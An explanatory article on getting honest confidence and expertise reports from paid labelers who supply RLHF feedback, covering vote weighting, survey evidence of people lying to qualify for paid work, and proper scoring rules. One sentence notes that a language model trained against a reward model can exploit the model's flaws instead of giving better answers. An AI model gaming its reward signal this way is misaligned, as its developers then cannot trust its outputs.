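# Eliciting honest self-assessments of competence from people who supply AI training feedback

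## What labelers are asked about themselves and what a false answer costs

Companies that build AI systems pay people to rate, compare, correct and write answers for those systems to learn from. They often also ask these people how sure they are of a judgment, how well they know a subject, and which degrees or licences they hold. A labeler, meaning anyone who supplies such feedback for pay, may win work or a better rate by giving a flattering answer. The requester, meaning the company, laboratory or contractor that pays, can check only some of what labelers say. Economists have worked out payment rules under which people earn the most by reporting honestly. Psychologists have studied the separate problem that people who intend to be honest still misjudge their own ability.

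### How human feedback trains a model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but without further training it will also reproduce false or harmful material from that text. Developers therefore usually train it next on answers that people wrote, and then on people's choices between answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

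Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's choices between model answers. Someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The labeler correctly chose the second answer. A labeler who did not follow South African politics could have chosen correctly only by guessing or by judging the answers' tone.

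Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, then

P(labeler prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labelers' choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point, because otherwise it can exploit flaws in the reward model instead of giving better answers. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

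The reward model generalizes from a wrong label to answers that no labeler saw, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If labelers who know no pharmacology keep choosing the dosage advice that sounds most confident, the language model learns to sound confident about dosages.

OpenAI's early projects found labelers on the freelancing site Upwork and through labeling firms such as Scale AI. Language models now do some of the ranking in people's place, at much lower cost, as Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, but human labeling is a large and increasingly specialized business. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages over $130 each, but pay varies widely, and much of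 the difference depends on what applicants claim to be. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), while a copywriting advertisement started at $45, according to a magazine story excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*.

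### Three kinds of self-assessment, and three uses for them

A self-assessment can concern one answer, a whole subject or a formal qualification, and different evidence would show each to be false. Records show whether a labeler holds a law licence. Skill in a subject is measured by accuracy, the share of a labeler's answers that are correct, so a requester needs a batch of answers to judge it. Confidence is the probability that a labeler assigns to their own answer being correct, and a single outcome cannot refute it, since a labeler who was honestly 70% sure can still be wrong. Only a long run of answers can show whether a labeler is well calibrated, meaning that 70% of the answers they give at 70% confidence are right.

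A labeler can have one of these qualities without the others. An attorney with a valid licence may know little about civil rights law. An accurate labeler may be badly calibrated, while a weak one who says "55%" and is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated. This labeler is more useful than the low accuracy suggests, because the requester knows how little to rely on each answer.

Requesters use labelers' self-assessments to hire people, assign tasks, decide how much each answer should count, and set pay. The incentive to exaggerate depends on the use. Labelers can gain from falsely claiming expertise when the claim gives them access to better-paid tasks. A confidence score used only to weight a vote earns the labeler nothing, so a labeler who cares only about money has no reason to inflate it. But labelers seldom know how their scores are used, and one who suspects that hesitant people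 will get less work later has a reason to report high confidence.

Published practice began by measuring labelers' reliability rather than asking them to report it. Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, left quality control to Scale AI, which had a few trusted labelers answer a large set of items and kept those on which several of them agreed. Scale then mixed these items, unmarked, into freelancers' ordinary work and kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability. Unmarked items with known answers are called gold questions. They blended in only at the start, because training changed the language model's output and the new items came to look different from the gold ones.

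In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked labelers to compare two summaries on a nine-point scale of how confident they were that one was better. For each labeler, the researchers looked for the point on the scale above which that person's choices could be expected to match their own 80% of the time. This allowed for labelers using the scale differently. They also paid by the hour, however many comparisons a labeler finished, so a confident answer earned no more than a hesitant one. Economists call a payment rule incentive compatible when a labeler expects to earn most by reporting truthfully. Hourly pay falls a little short of that because it removes the reward for exaggerating but doesn't reward the effort of working out how sure one is.

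Self-assessment entered hiring with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wanted a team that could together recognize offensive material about many different groups, but they could not legally hire on demographic criteria. So they asked candidates, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" The other three criteria were tests. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers on each task. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, looking for a score of about 6 out of 7. The paper describes no comparable check on the topics and groups that candidates named.

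For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers went back to single answers. They gathered more than a million comparisons and had labelers grade each choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta's safety reward model agreed with labelers far more often when they gave the highest grade. On safety comparisons held out of training, it picked the labeler's choice 94.3% of the time for "significantly better" and 55.3% of the time, close to chance, for "negligibly better/unsure". But these grades measure the size of a difference at least as much as the labeler's certainty about it, since a labeler can be quite certain that an answer is only slightly better.

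Since then, pay has come to depend more on credentials. When a recruiter advertises one hourly rate for attorneys and another for copywriters, a labeler's most valuable self-assessment comes before they answer any questions.

### When "competence" makes sense

None of these reports means much unless the labeler's judgments can be right or wrong. Coyne's paper helps here by distinguishing three roles for those judgments. Labelers may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what some community believes. Or they may have a right to a say in how the system behaves because they represent the public.

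In Coyne's example of a medication dosage, the dose is either correct or incorrect. The labeler acts as a witness to that fact, so it makes sense to ask how much pharmacology they know. When labelers stand in for the designers, a competent labeler is one who predicts what the designers would say. Whether it is offensive to repeat the swear words in a popular song is a harder case. The standard there is the community's attitudes, and a requester can either look for people who judge those attitudes accurately or poll a representative sample, whose members need no special skill.

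A labeler's stated confidence can't be scored for accuracy when labelers speak only for themselves. Suppose a requester wants to know which of two tones people like, or wants the public to decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer (the second is Coyne's example of authority). A labeler who says "I am 85% sure I prefer this one" may be reporting a mild preference or some doubt about their own taste, but no answer key could exist for scoring the 85%. Coyne argues that gold questions and agreement rates are also inappropriate when labelers represent a population, because their disagreement is part of what the requester wants to learn. A bonus for agreement would encourage labelers to hide that disagreement.

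Coyne faults the InstructGPT question as inconsistent with the rest of the pipeline. The researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened candidates for agreement with themselves, yet they also asked about an independent ability to spot offence against particular groups. This verdict seems too strict, even on Coyne's own terms. Coyne allows that designers may prefer to track what a community thinks, and labelers who know the community serve that purpose. The InstructGPT team plausibly wanted exactly that, but lacked a way to tell whether the candidates who claimed such knowledge had it.

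Many real comparisons mix these roles. For example, one medical answer may give the right dose brusquely, while the other gives the wrong dose kindly. Coyne advises splitting such judgments into separate dimensions, and this applies equally to self-assessment. A requester can sensibly ask how sure a labeler is about the dose, but should not ask the same about the manner.

### The price of an inflated claim

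In *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether developers could improve a model's alignment by weighting training signals by the confidence that human raters express. Developers could give less weight to a person's hesitant choices, or to raters who are badly calibrated. AISI assumes that the outputs have a quality one could in theory know, so the question is about evidence. It also calls the task a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that builds rules for people with interests of their own. Yet its list of sources of human error, such as limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, leaves out money, which a small example shows it should include.

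Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, equally likely beforehand, and labelers who err independently of one another. A labeler of accuracy p says "A" with probability p if A is right, and with probability 1 − p if B is right. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

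ln(odds on A) = sum of ln(p/(1 − p)) over those who voted A, minus the same sum over those who voted B.

The requester does best by choosing A when the weighted total is positive, with each vote weighted by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the labeler's probability of being right. A labeler who only guesses has p = 0.5 and a weight of zero. The weight has no upper limit, so anyone who claims to be right 100% of the time and is believed will outvote everyone else.

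Now let one labeler have accuracy 0.9 and two others 0.6. The weights are ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for the expert and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for each of the others. The two together reach only 0.81, so the expert always decides and the verdicts are right 90% of the time. If all three claim 0.9, the weights are equal and the weighted vote becomes a simple majority. The majority is right when the expert is right and at least one of the others is too, or when the expert is wrong and both others are right:

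0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.792.

Accuracy falls from 90% to 79.2%, which raises the number of wrong verdicts per thousand questions from 100 to 208. The entire loss comes from questions on which the expert disagrees with all the other labelers.

| How the votes fall | Share of questions | Verdict right, true weights | Verdict right, all claim 0.9 | What the requester then believes |
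|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| Expert and one other against one | 48% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Expert alone against two | 18% | 80% | 20% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the requester adopts an answer that has a 20% chance of being right but believes the chance is 90%.

One weaker labeler can cause the full loss without colluding with the other. If one claims 90% and the other honestly says 60%, any two votes outweigh the third, and accuracy drops to 79.2%. If both exaggerate, each needs to claim only a little over 75%. The expert can cause the same loss by understating their own accuracy. If the expert claims less than about 69% and the other two are honest, the other two outvote the expert whenever they agree.

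Assuming that labelers make independent errors overstates the benefit of voting. In the summarization project, the most common label among three labelers matched the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for a single label. Three independent labelers at 72% would have reached about 81% by majority. Part of the shortfall may come from using the researchers' labels as the standard, since Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on the comparisons they checked most closely. Shared mistakes on hard items are also a likely cause. Most of the project's comparisons, moreover, had only one labeler, so no one else could outvote a wrong label. In those cases, a self-assessment can affect only how heavily that label counts in training.

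### Why a report comes out false

The reason a number is wrong does not change the three-labeler arithmetic, but it does change the remedy. Some people overstate their competence because they gain from it, whether by rounding up a confidence score or committing outright fraud. A requester can respond by checking the claim, changing the reward for it, or making sure the answer cannot hurt the person who gives it. Stiennon and colleagues took the last approach when they surveyed their labelers' demographics. The survey was optional and anonymous, and they told labelers that it would not affect hiring or firing. This approach works for a survey but does not help a requester who wants the answer in order to decide whom to hire.

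Other labelers misjudge their own accuracy. A labeler who is right 60% of the time but believes it is 90% will report 90% even under the best payment rule, because the rule pays them for reporting what they believe. The requester has to measure accuracy and then either show labelers their own record or correct their numbers before using them, as the summarization project did with per-labeler thresholds.

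Sometimes the question itself is badly designed. InstructGPT's candidates reported what they were "comfortable" identifying, but someone can be comfortable with the task and bad at it, or skilled and reluctant. The lowest grade in *Llama 2* has a similar defect. A labeler who studied both answers and found them equally good and a labeler who understood neither would both honestly tick "negligibly better/unsure". The requester can't distinguish them with a bonus or an audit, but could by offering "negligibly better" and "unsure" as separate options.

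## Evidence that people misstate their skill, on purpose and by mistake

Researchers can measure how often people misstate their skill only if they have another way to learn the truth. The truth is easier to check for simple facts than for expertise, so the best experiments on deliberate lying concern facts such as age, gender and vaccination status. Someone who falsely claims to be over 35 to get into a paid survey has much the same incentive as a labeler who falsely claims a chemistry degree to get into a better-paid project, although the labeler usually has more money at stake.

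### Lying to qualify for paid work

Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, invited a nationally representative panel of US adults to answer a one-minute questionnaire about vaccines, and 2,275 responded. The researchers randomly divided them into seven groups of about 325. People in the control group qualified for a $5 payment if they had ever had any vaccine, as nearly everyone has. They were also asked whether they had had a flu vaccine in the past six months, and 52.2% said yes. This answer did not affect whether they qualified. Three other groups, offered $5, $10 or $20, were told that only people with a recent flu vaccine could take part and be paid. Of these three, the group offered $5 reported a recent flu vaccine 63.1% of the time.

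Chance aside, about 52.2% of each group should really have had the vaccine. The extra 10.9 percentage points must therefore have come from the 47.8% who had not, which gives an estimate of how many ineligible people lied:

(63.1 − 52.2) / (100 − 52.2) = 10.9 / 47.8 = 22.8%.

The remaining three groups could take part only if they had *not* had a recent flu vaccine. The researchers estimated that between 10.5% and 19.9% of the vaccinated people in these groups denied it, so people lied in whichever direction made them eligible.

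This method cannot identify which people lied, and the percentages are rough because the true vaccination rate could plausibly have been from 46% to 58%. There is little doubt about the effect itself, though, because at each level of payment, people who qualified only if they had recently been vaccinated reported a recent vaccination 15 to 21 percentage points more often than people who qualified only if they had not.

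Larger payments did not produce more lying. Reported vaccination was 63.1% at $5, 62.8% at $10 and 62.1% at $20. This may offer only limited reassurance to a requester who pays experts well, because the payments differed by at most $15. Claiming to be an attorney can move a labeler from a project that pays $45 an hour to one that pays $400 an hour.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, keep the same ID across studies, so researchers can compare what workers claim with what they said earlier, when they had no reason to lie. Hydock (2017), in *Assessing and overcoming participant dishonesty in online data collection*, had records on about 45,000 workers. One task, advertised in capital letters as for women only, paid 50 cents for a seven-minute survey. The instructions warned that workers risked losing their pay if their past answers contradicted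 the claim. Even so, of the 240 participants with earlier records, 31 (12.9%) had previously said they were male. In a similar task for people over 35, 13 of 124 (10.5%) had previously given a younger age.

Some of these people were careless rather than dishonest. Nine of the 31 men gave their gender as male again at the end of the survey, and eight of the 13 younger workers gave their real age, which suggests that they had ignored the restriction or never read it. Without them, the figures fall to 9.2% for gender and 4% for age. Hydock also paid 10 cents to other workers to answer a dozen background questions, but they didn't know which answer would lead to the 50-cent survey. Among those who qualified, 1.9% contradicted their earlier records on gender and none on age. Since about 1% of answers in the database were inconsistent anyway, stating the requirement openly seems to have caused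 nearly all of the misreporting.

Other MTurk studies found more misrepresentation. *Do imposters threaten data quality?* (Drummey and Kan, 2018) reports that 55.8% of participants in one study and 21.8% in another had misrepresented themselves to meet a stated requirement. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four studies in which a substantial number of workers lied about characteristics such as their demographics or the products they owned. Some lied when the requirement was stated, while others inferred it from having been rejected once or from having taken similar studies. Keeping a requirement secret may therefore not help if rejected applicants can try again.

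### Why rare skills attract mostly impostors

Fernandez Lynch and colleagues estimated the share of ineligible people who lie, while the MTurk studies measured the share of accepted participants who had lied. These two percentages can differ widely when few applicants qualify.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a project that needs a rare qualification. Only 2% of them have it, and 5% of the others falsely claim it. The requester admits 20 qualified people and 49 impostors (5% of 980), so 71% of the team is unqualified even though 95% of the unqualified applicants told the truth. In general, if a share q of applicants qualify and a share d of the rest lie, then

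share of impostors = (1 − q)d / [q + (1 − q)d].

| Applicants who qualify | Impostors if 5% of the rest lie | If 10% lie | If 20% lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 20% | 17% | 29% | 44% |
| 10% | 31% | 47% | 64% |
| 2% | 71% | 83% | 91% |

The right-hand column is close to the higher rates that Fernandez Lynch and colleagues estimated. Even so, impostors made up only about 17% of those who qualified in their survey's $5 group, because roughly half of the public had really had the vaccine. At the bottom of the table, most screening answers are honest but most participants are impostors, as the subtitle of Chandler and Paolacci's paper describes.

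Hydock's results show that the share of impostors can be a misleading measure of honesty. Impostors made up 12.9% of workers on the task for women and 10.5% on the task for people over 35. But among the workers who answered the disguised questions, 48% were ineligible on gender and 72% on age. If the open advertisements reached the same mix of people, about 16% of the men took the task for women, while only about 4% of the younger workers took the one for people over 35. This is a rough calculation, since many ineligible workers will have scrolled past the advertisements, but it suggests that ineligible workers lied at very different rates on the two tasks.

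Making people somewhat more honest achieves little for a requester who needs a rare skill. If only 2% of applicants have the skill, halving the share of unqualified applicants who lie, from 5% to 2.5%, still leaves 55% of the team unqualified. Getting that figure below 10% would mean that no more than about one in 440 unqualified applicants could lie. Recruiting where the skill is more common, such as through a professional body, helps much more. If half the applicants have the skill, the original 5% rate of lying leaves 5% of the team unqualified.

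Impostors may also be conscientious workers. Drummey and Kan found that people who had lied about themselves were as attentive as everyone else, and that the harm from lying seemed to depend on how closely the faked characteristic was related to what the study measured. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues found no significant difference in attitudes to vaccines between the control group and people who had an incentive to lie, but the latter included so few impostors that a difference would have been hard to detect. A requester who hires pharmacologists to judge dosages can expect more harm, because the value of the answers depends on the expertise being faked. An attention check will not catch an impostor who reads carefully but knows no pharmacology.

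### Reports from the AI feedback industry

Journalists have found similar conduct in AI feedback work. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts an investigation by the magazine *Inc.* into "Bulba Experts", a program in which Scale AI was supposed to provide experts in various fields to help train Google's models. Internal documents that *Inc.* obtained, covering March 2023 to April 2024, described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and machine-generated reasoning. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work said that clients required certain degrees for some projects but that nobody verified them. A former contributor said that many people lacked the advanced degrees the work required.

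A Scale AI spokesperson said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. This may well be true of gibberish, but it does not address the point about degrees, because an unqualified person who writes fluent, plausible mistakes does not look like a spammer. Some of the company's countermeasures were also very crude. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, which would shut out honest experts there along with the spammers.

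AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on Outlier, a labeling platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier pays workers according to the country they live in, so an account registered in Europe or North America is valuable to someone elsewhere. A reporter posing as a Spanish resident met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an account in the reporter's name. The reporter broke off contact when the application reached Outlier's photo ID check. In another test, the reporters offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work on it. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer with them, and one said the Canadian owner of another account gave him 50%.

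A requester could confirm that the passport and degree behind such an account are genuine and still not know who is answering the questions. But a false identity does not prove a lack of skill. One of the Kenyan workers specialized in mathematical problem-solving, and the one with the Canadian account said he took care to avoid being suspended for poor work. These workers were hiding where they lived, and nobody outside the platform can tell how good their answers were. Outlier did not directly answer AlgorithmWatch's questions, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and closes suspicious accounts.

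Labelers who are honest about who they are can also pass off a machine's judgment as their own. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models, two of whom said firms had dismissed people for using AI. One of the three admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had employed two of them, said its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. If such a labeler reports being 90% sure, the figure reflects their trust in a chatbot, and their degree is little guide to the quality of the answer.

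Cox also heard from a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes chose the worst response on purpose, or chose at random, to sabotage the training. A person has to know which response is worst to pick it deliberately, so even a perfect measure of this contractor's skill would have given the requester false reassurance.

These reports can't show how common the conduct is. One of Cox's sources said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but that is only an impression. Even an exact count of dismissals would leave out people who weren't caught and include any whom reviewers wrongly accused. A document from one OpenAI project tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable, so they have to rely on signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously quick work. Dismissals can also rise because a company has become stricter,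 and an Outlier worker told AlgorithmWatch that this had happened there.

The account traders' own figures are especially doubtful. One boasted of getting ten false accounts a day ready for work. When AlgorithmWatch's reporter tried to buy an account from another, the trader took $100, demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. Some traders are evidently swindlers selling accounts that may not exist.

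The survey experiments measure how often people lie, but only about age and vaccination, and among people earning small sums. The industry reports cover AI labelers but lack the total number of workers needed to calculate a rate. Together they justify checking claims of expertise, but the rate of lying among AI labelers is still unknown, so a requester who puts 5% or 20% into the impostor formula is guessing.

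### How well people judge their own ability

The impostor formula applies to honest mistakes as well as lies, so accurate self-assessment matters as much as honesty. If 5% of unqualified applicants sincerely believe they qualify, 71% of the team will still be unqualified.

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses of studies comparing people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or the judgments of supervisors and teachers. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship between self-ratings and measured performance and 1 means a perfect one. Correlations in the individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63.

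The table shows what a correlation of 0.29 means for hiring, assuming that self-ratings and skill both follow a bell curve. It gives the chance that, of two random applicants, the one with the higher self-rating is more skilled. It also shows what happens if a requester tries to hire the most skilled fifth of applicants by choosing the fifth who rate themselves highest.

| Ability | Correlation | Higher self-rater of two is more skilled | Most skilled fifth who get hired |
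|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal skills | 0.09 | 53% | 24% |
| Medical skills | 0.22 | 57% | 29% |
| Average of all 22 | 0.29 | 59% | 33% |
| Language competence | 0.63 | 72% | 52% |

A coin toss would give 50% in the third column and random hiring would give 20% in the last, so self-ratings do better than chance, but typically not by much. With 1,000 applicants and the average correlation, the 200 people hired would include about 65 of the 200 most skilled and about 67 people of below-median skill.

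Self-ratings may agree weakly with measured performance partly because the measures are flawed. When a supervisor or teacher misjudges someone, an accurate self-rating looks wrong. Zell and Krizan found closer agreement when performance was measured objectively, when tasks were familiar or simple, and when people rated a specific ability instead of a broad one. In their example, people's ratings of their free-throw shooting should predict their free throws better than ratings of their general athleticism. Someone asked about athleticism can think of the sports they are good at.

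The same applies when a requester asks a labeler about "medicine". A nurse and a radiologist can both honestly answer "expert" while thinking of different things. "How many of these ten questions about drug interactions would you get right?" is less ambiguous, and the requester can compare the answer with a score. The findings on familiarity and complexity are less encouraging. Comparing two long machine-written answers on a specialist subject is complex, and a new labeler has probably never done it, so years of feedback from patients and colleagues may not help a doctor much in predicting how well they will do.

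Correlations also measure only whether self-assessments rank people in the right order. Suppose three labelers with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% claim 80%, 90% and 100%. The correlation is perfect, so a requester who wants to hire the best labeler can choose the one with the highest claim. But each labeler overstates their accuracy by 20 points, which would mislead a requester who used the claims to weight votes. The studies that Zell and Krizan pooled are therefore more relevant to choosing people than to using their confidence in individual answers.

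### Do the least skilled overrate themselves most?

Zell and Krizan note a long-standing view that people who lack competence have the least insight into their own ability, because they need some knowledge of a subject to recognize their mistakes in it. Psychologists call this the Dunning–Kruger effect. A later meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found that, as expected, the lowest-scoring quarter of people overestimated their performance by 37 percentile points on average, and the highest-scoring quarter underestimated theirs by 20. The overall correlation between estimated and actual performance was 0.32, similar to Zell and Krizan's.

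A large part of that pattern would appear even if everyone were equally bad at judging themselves. Someone at the very bottom can hardly guess too low, and someone at the top can hardly guess too high, so random errors push the estimates of both towards the middle. Suppose that everyone's estimate tracks their true rank with a correlation of 0.32, that estimates are as spread out as true ranks, and that people at all levels share about 9 points of optimism, which is half the difference between the 37 and the 20. The average estimate is then

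estimated percentile = 50 + 9 + 0.32 × (true percentile − 50).

The lowest quarter has an average true percentile of 12.5, but its members would place themselves at the 47th on average, 34.5 points too high. Members of the highest quarter, whose true average is 87.5, would place themselves at the 71st, 16.5 points too low. Both figures are within about 4 points of what the meta-analysis found, even though the calculation doesn't assume that unskilled people have less insight into their own skill than skilled people do. The remaining gap disappears if people also avoid extreme guesses, making their estimates somewhat less spread out than their true ranks.

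Random error in test scores adds to the effect. Of labelers whose true accuracy is 75%, about 8% will get five or fewer questions right out of ten through bad luck. If they had estimated their accuracy at 75%, they would look like overconfident members of the bottom group even though their estimate was correct.

The psychological explanation could still be right. The meta-analysis itself favors it, because the correlation changed with features of the task and of the study, such as when people made their estimates. But those features could just as well make everyone's estimates more or less noisy. Better evidence would be that unskilled people's estimates remain less accurate than skilled people's after researchers allow for errors in the test and for the ends of the scale.

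A requester should discount the claims of low scorers whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects what to do next. If people misjudge themselves because they do not know the subject, they will keep doing so until they learn it. If the estimates are mostly noise, narrower questions and regular feedback should help labelers at every level. Asking about accuracy instead of rank would also help, because a labeler working alone has little way of knowing how good everyone else is.

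### Skilled people who hold back

Understatement gets less attention than exaggeration, perhaps because nobody complains when a person they hired turns out to be better than they said. But it also leads requesters to miss skilled people. In the example of 1,000 applicants, about 135 of the 200 most skilled miss out because others rated themselves more highly. Even for language competence, which people judge most accurately in themselves, nearly half of the most skilled fifth would miss out.

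Fixed cutoffs cause the same trouble. Suppose a requester accepts only applicants who place themselves in the top quarter. In the later meta-analysis, people who were in the top quarter placed themselves, on average, at about the 67th percentile, so a typical one would be rejected. Regression towards the middle accounts for much of this modesty, as it does for the overconfidence at the other end, but the requester still loses these people. Lowering the cutoff to the 50th percentile would let most of them in. It would also let in many of the weakest applicants, because the bottom quarter places itself at about the 50th percentile on average, fewer than 20 points below the top quarter's self-rating, even though the two groups are 75 points apart in skill.

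Other skilled people never apply. Zell and Krizan cite research in which people who underrated their competence did not pursue careers in which they might have succeeded. A requester cannot find such people by checking applications more closely, and their absence raises the share of impostors among those who claim a qualification. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 applicants had the rare qualification and 49 others falsely claimed it. If a quarter of the 20 doubt that they are expert enough and say so, that leaves 15 qualified people and the same 49 impostors, and the share of impostors rises from 71% to 77%.

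## Paying for stated confidence when some answers can be checked

A labeler who misstates their confidence loses nothing unless someone checks it against whether their answers were correct. Gold questions, whose answers are already known, make that check possible for part of the work. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) bases each labeler's pay on those questions alone. Labelers can't tell which questions will count, so they have to treat every question as if it might. Crowdsourcing platforms let requesters pay workers but not fine them, so payments can't be negative.

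### Why ordinary pay gives no reason to be truthful

Flat pay, like the hourly rate in the summarization project, doesn't depend on stated confidence. If labelers are instead paid for each correct answer, they can expect to earn the most by choosing the answer they think is most likely, but their stated confidence still doesn't affect their pay. Someone who is 70% sure expects to earn 70 cents from a $1 question whether they report 55% or 100%.

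An obvious repair is to pay labelers their stated confidence when they are right and the remainder when they are wrong, so that a report of 80% earns 80 cents or 20 cents. This makes matters worse. If a labeler is 70% sure and reports q, the average payment is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which keeps rising until q reaches 100%. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides on measuring beliefs, shows that under this linear rule anyone who is more than 50% sure should claim certainty. The requester would be paying people to exaggerate.

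### The quadratic rule

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a payment from a stated probability and the outcome. It is proper if people can never expect to earn more by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if they always expect to earn less by doing so. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) classifies paying per correct answer as proper but not strictly proper, because the truthful report is only one of many that earn the same.

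The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Let y be 1 if the labeler's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The payment in dollars is

1 − (y − q)².

A labeler whose true confidence is p but who reports q receives 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and 1 − q² with probability 1 − p. The average is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

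The term p(1 − p) is the expected loss from the labeler's real uncertainty, and it is the same whatever the labeler reports. Misreporting adds an expected loss of (q − p)², which is zero only when q = p. At p = 0.7, a truthful report earns 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 on average, while a report of 0.9 earns 0.79 − 0.04 = 0.75. The table compares this rule with others, including the logarithmic rule described below.

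| Report of a labeler who is 70% sure | Pay per correct answer | Linear rule | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | minus infinity |

The rule reduces the pay of labelers who are sincerely overconfident, but it does not correct their overconfidence. A labeler who is right 60% of the time but sincerely reports 90% confidence expects to earn 91 cents a question and averages 67 cents. Accurately reporting 60% would have earned an average of 76 cents.

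There is also a trap in applying the rule to people's own answers. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of these methods, assume that the report has no influence on the outcome. A weather forecaster can't make it rain, but a labeler chooses the answer whose correctness is then scored. Asked for a drug's maximum dose, a labeler could write an absurd figure, report 0% confidence and collect the full dollar. On questions with two possible answers, the requester can prevent this by accepting only reports between 50% and 100%. For other questions, it helps to halve the score and add 50 cents for a right answer:

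½[1 − (y − q)²] + ½y.

This rule, which also appears in Healy's slides, is still strictly proper. A truthful labeler now expects to earn (1 + p²)/2, which rises with p, so labelers earn the most on average by giving the answer they most believe. The rule also pays less for ignorance, since someone who guesses between two answers and honestly reports 50% averages 62.5 cents, compared with the 75 cents they would get under the plain quadratic rule. But the expected loss from misreporting is also half as large as under the plain rule.

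### The logarithmic rule and the general form

The logarithmic rule, which dates back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, gives a score of ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. The average score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p, so this rule is strictly proper too.

The two rules differ most in how much they penalize confident wrong answers. Under the quadratic rule, a labeler who is wrong after claiming 99% confidence ends up only 2 cents better off than if they had claimed 100%. Under the logarithmic rule, a wrong answer scores −2.3 at 90% confidence, −4.6 at 99%, −6.9 at 99.9% and minus infinity at 100%. The logarithmic rule suits a requester who weights votes by ln(p/(1 − p)), because that weight, like the penalty, grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

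But nobody can collect an infinite penalty. A requester could accept only reports q from 1% to 99% and pay 1 + ln(q)/ln(100) dollars for a right answer and 1 + ln(1 − q)/ln(100) for a wrong one, which keeps payments between zero and just under a dollar. Schlag and colleagues note that a rule cut off this way is no longer strictly proper. A labeler who is 99.9% sure has to report 99%, but one whose confidence is between 1% and 99% still does best to report it truthfully.

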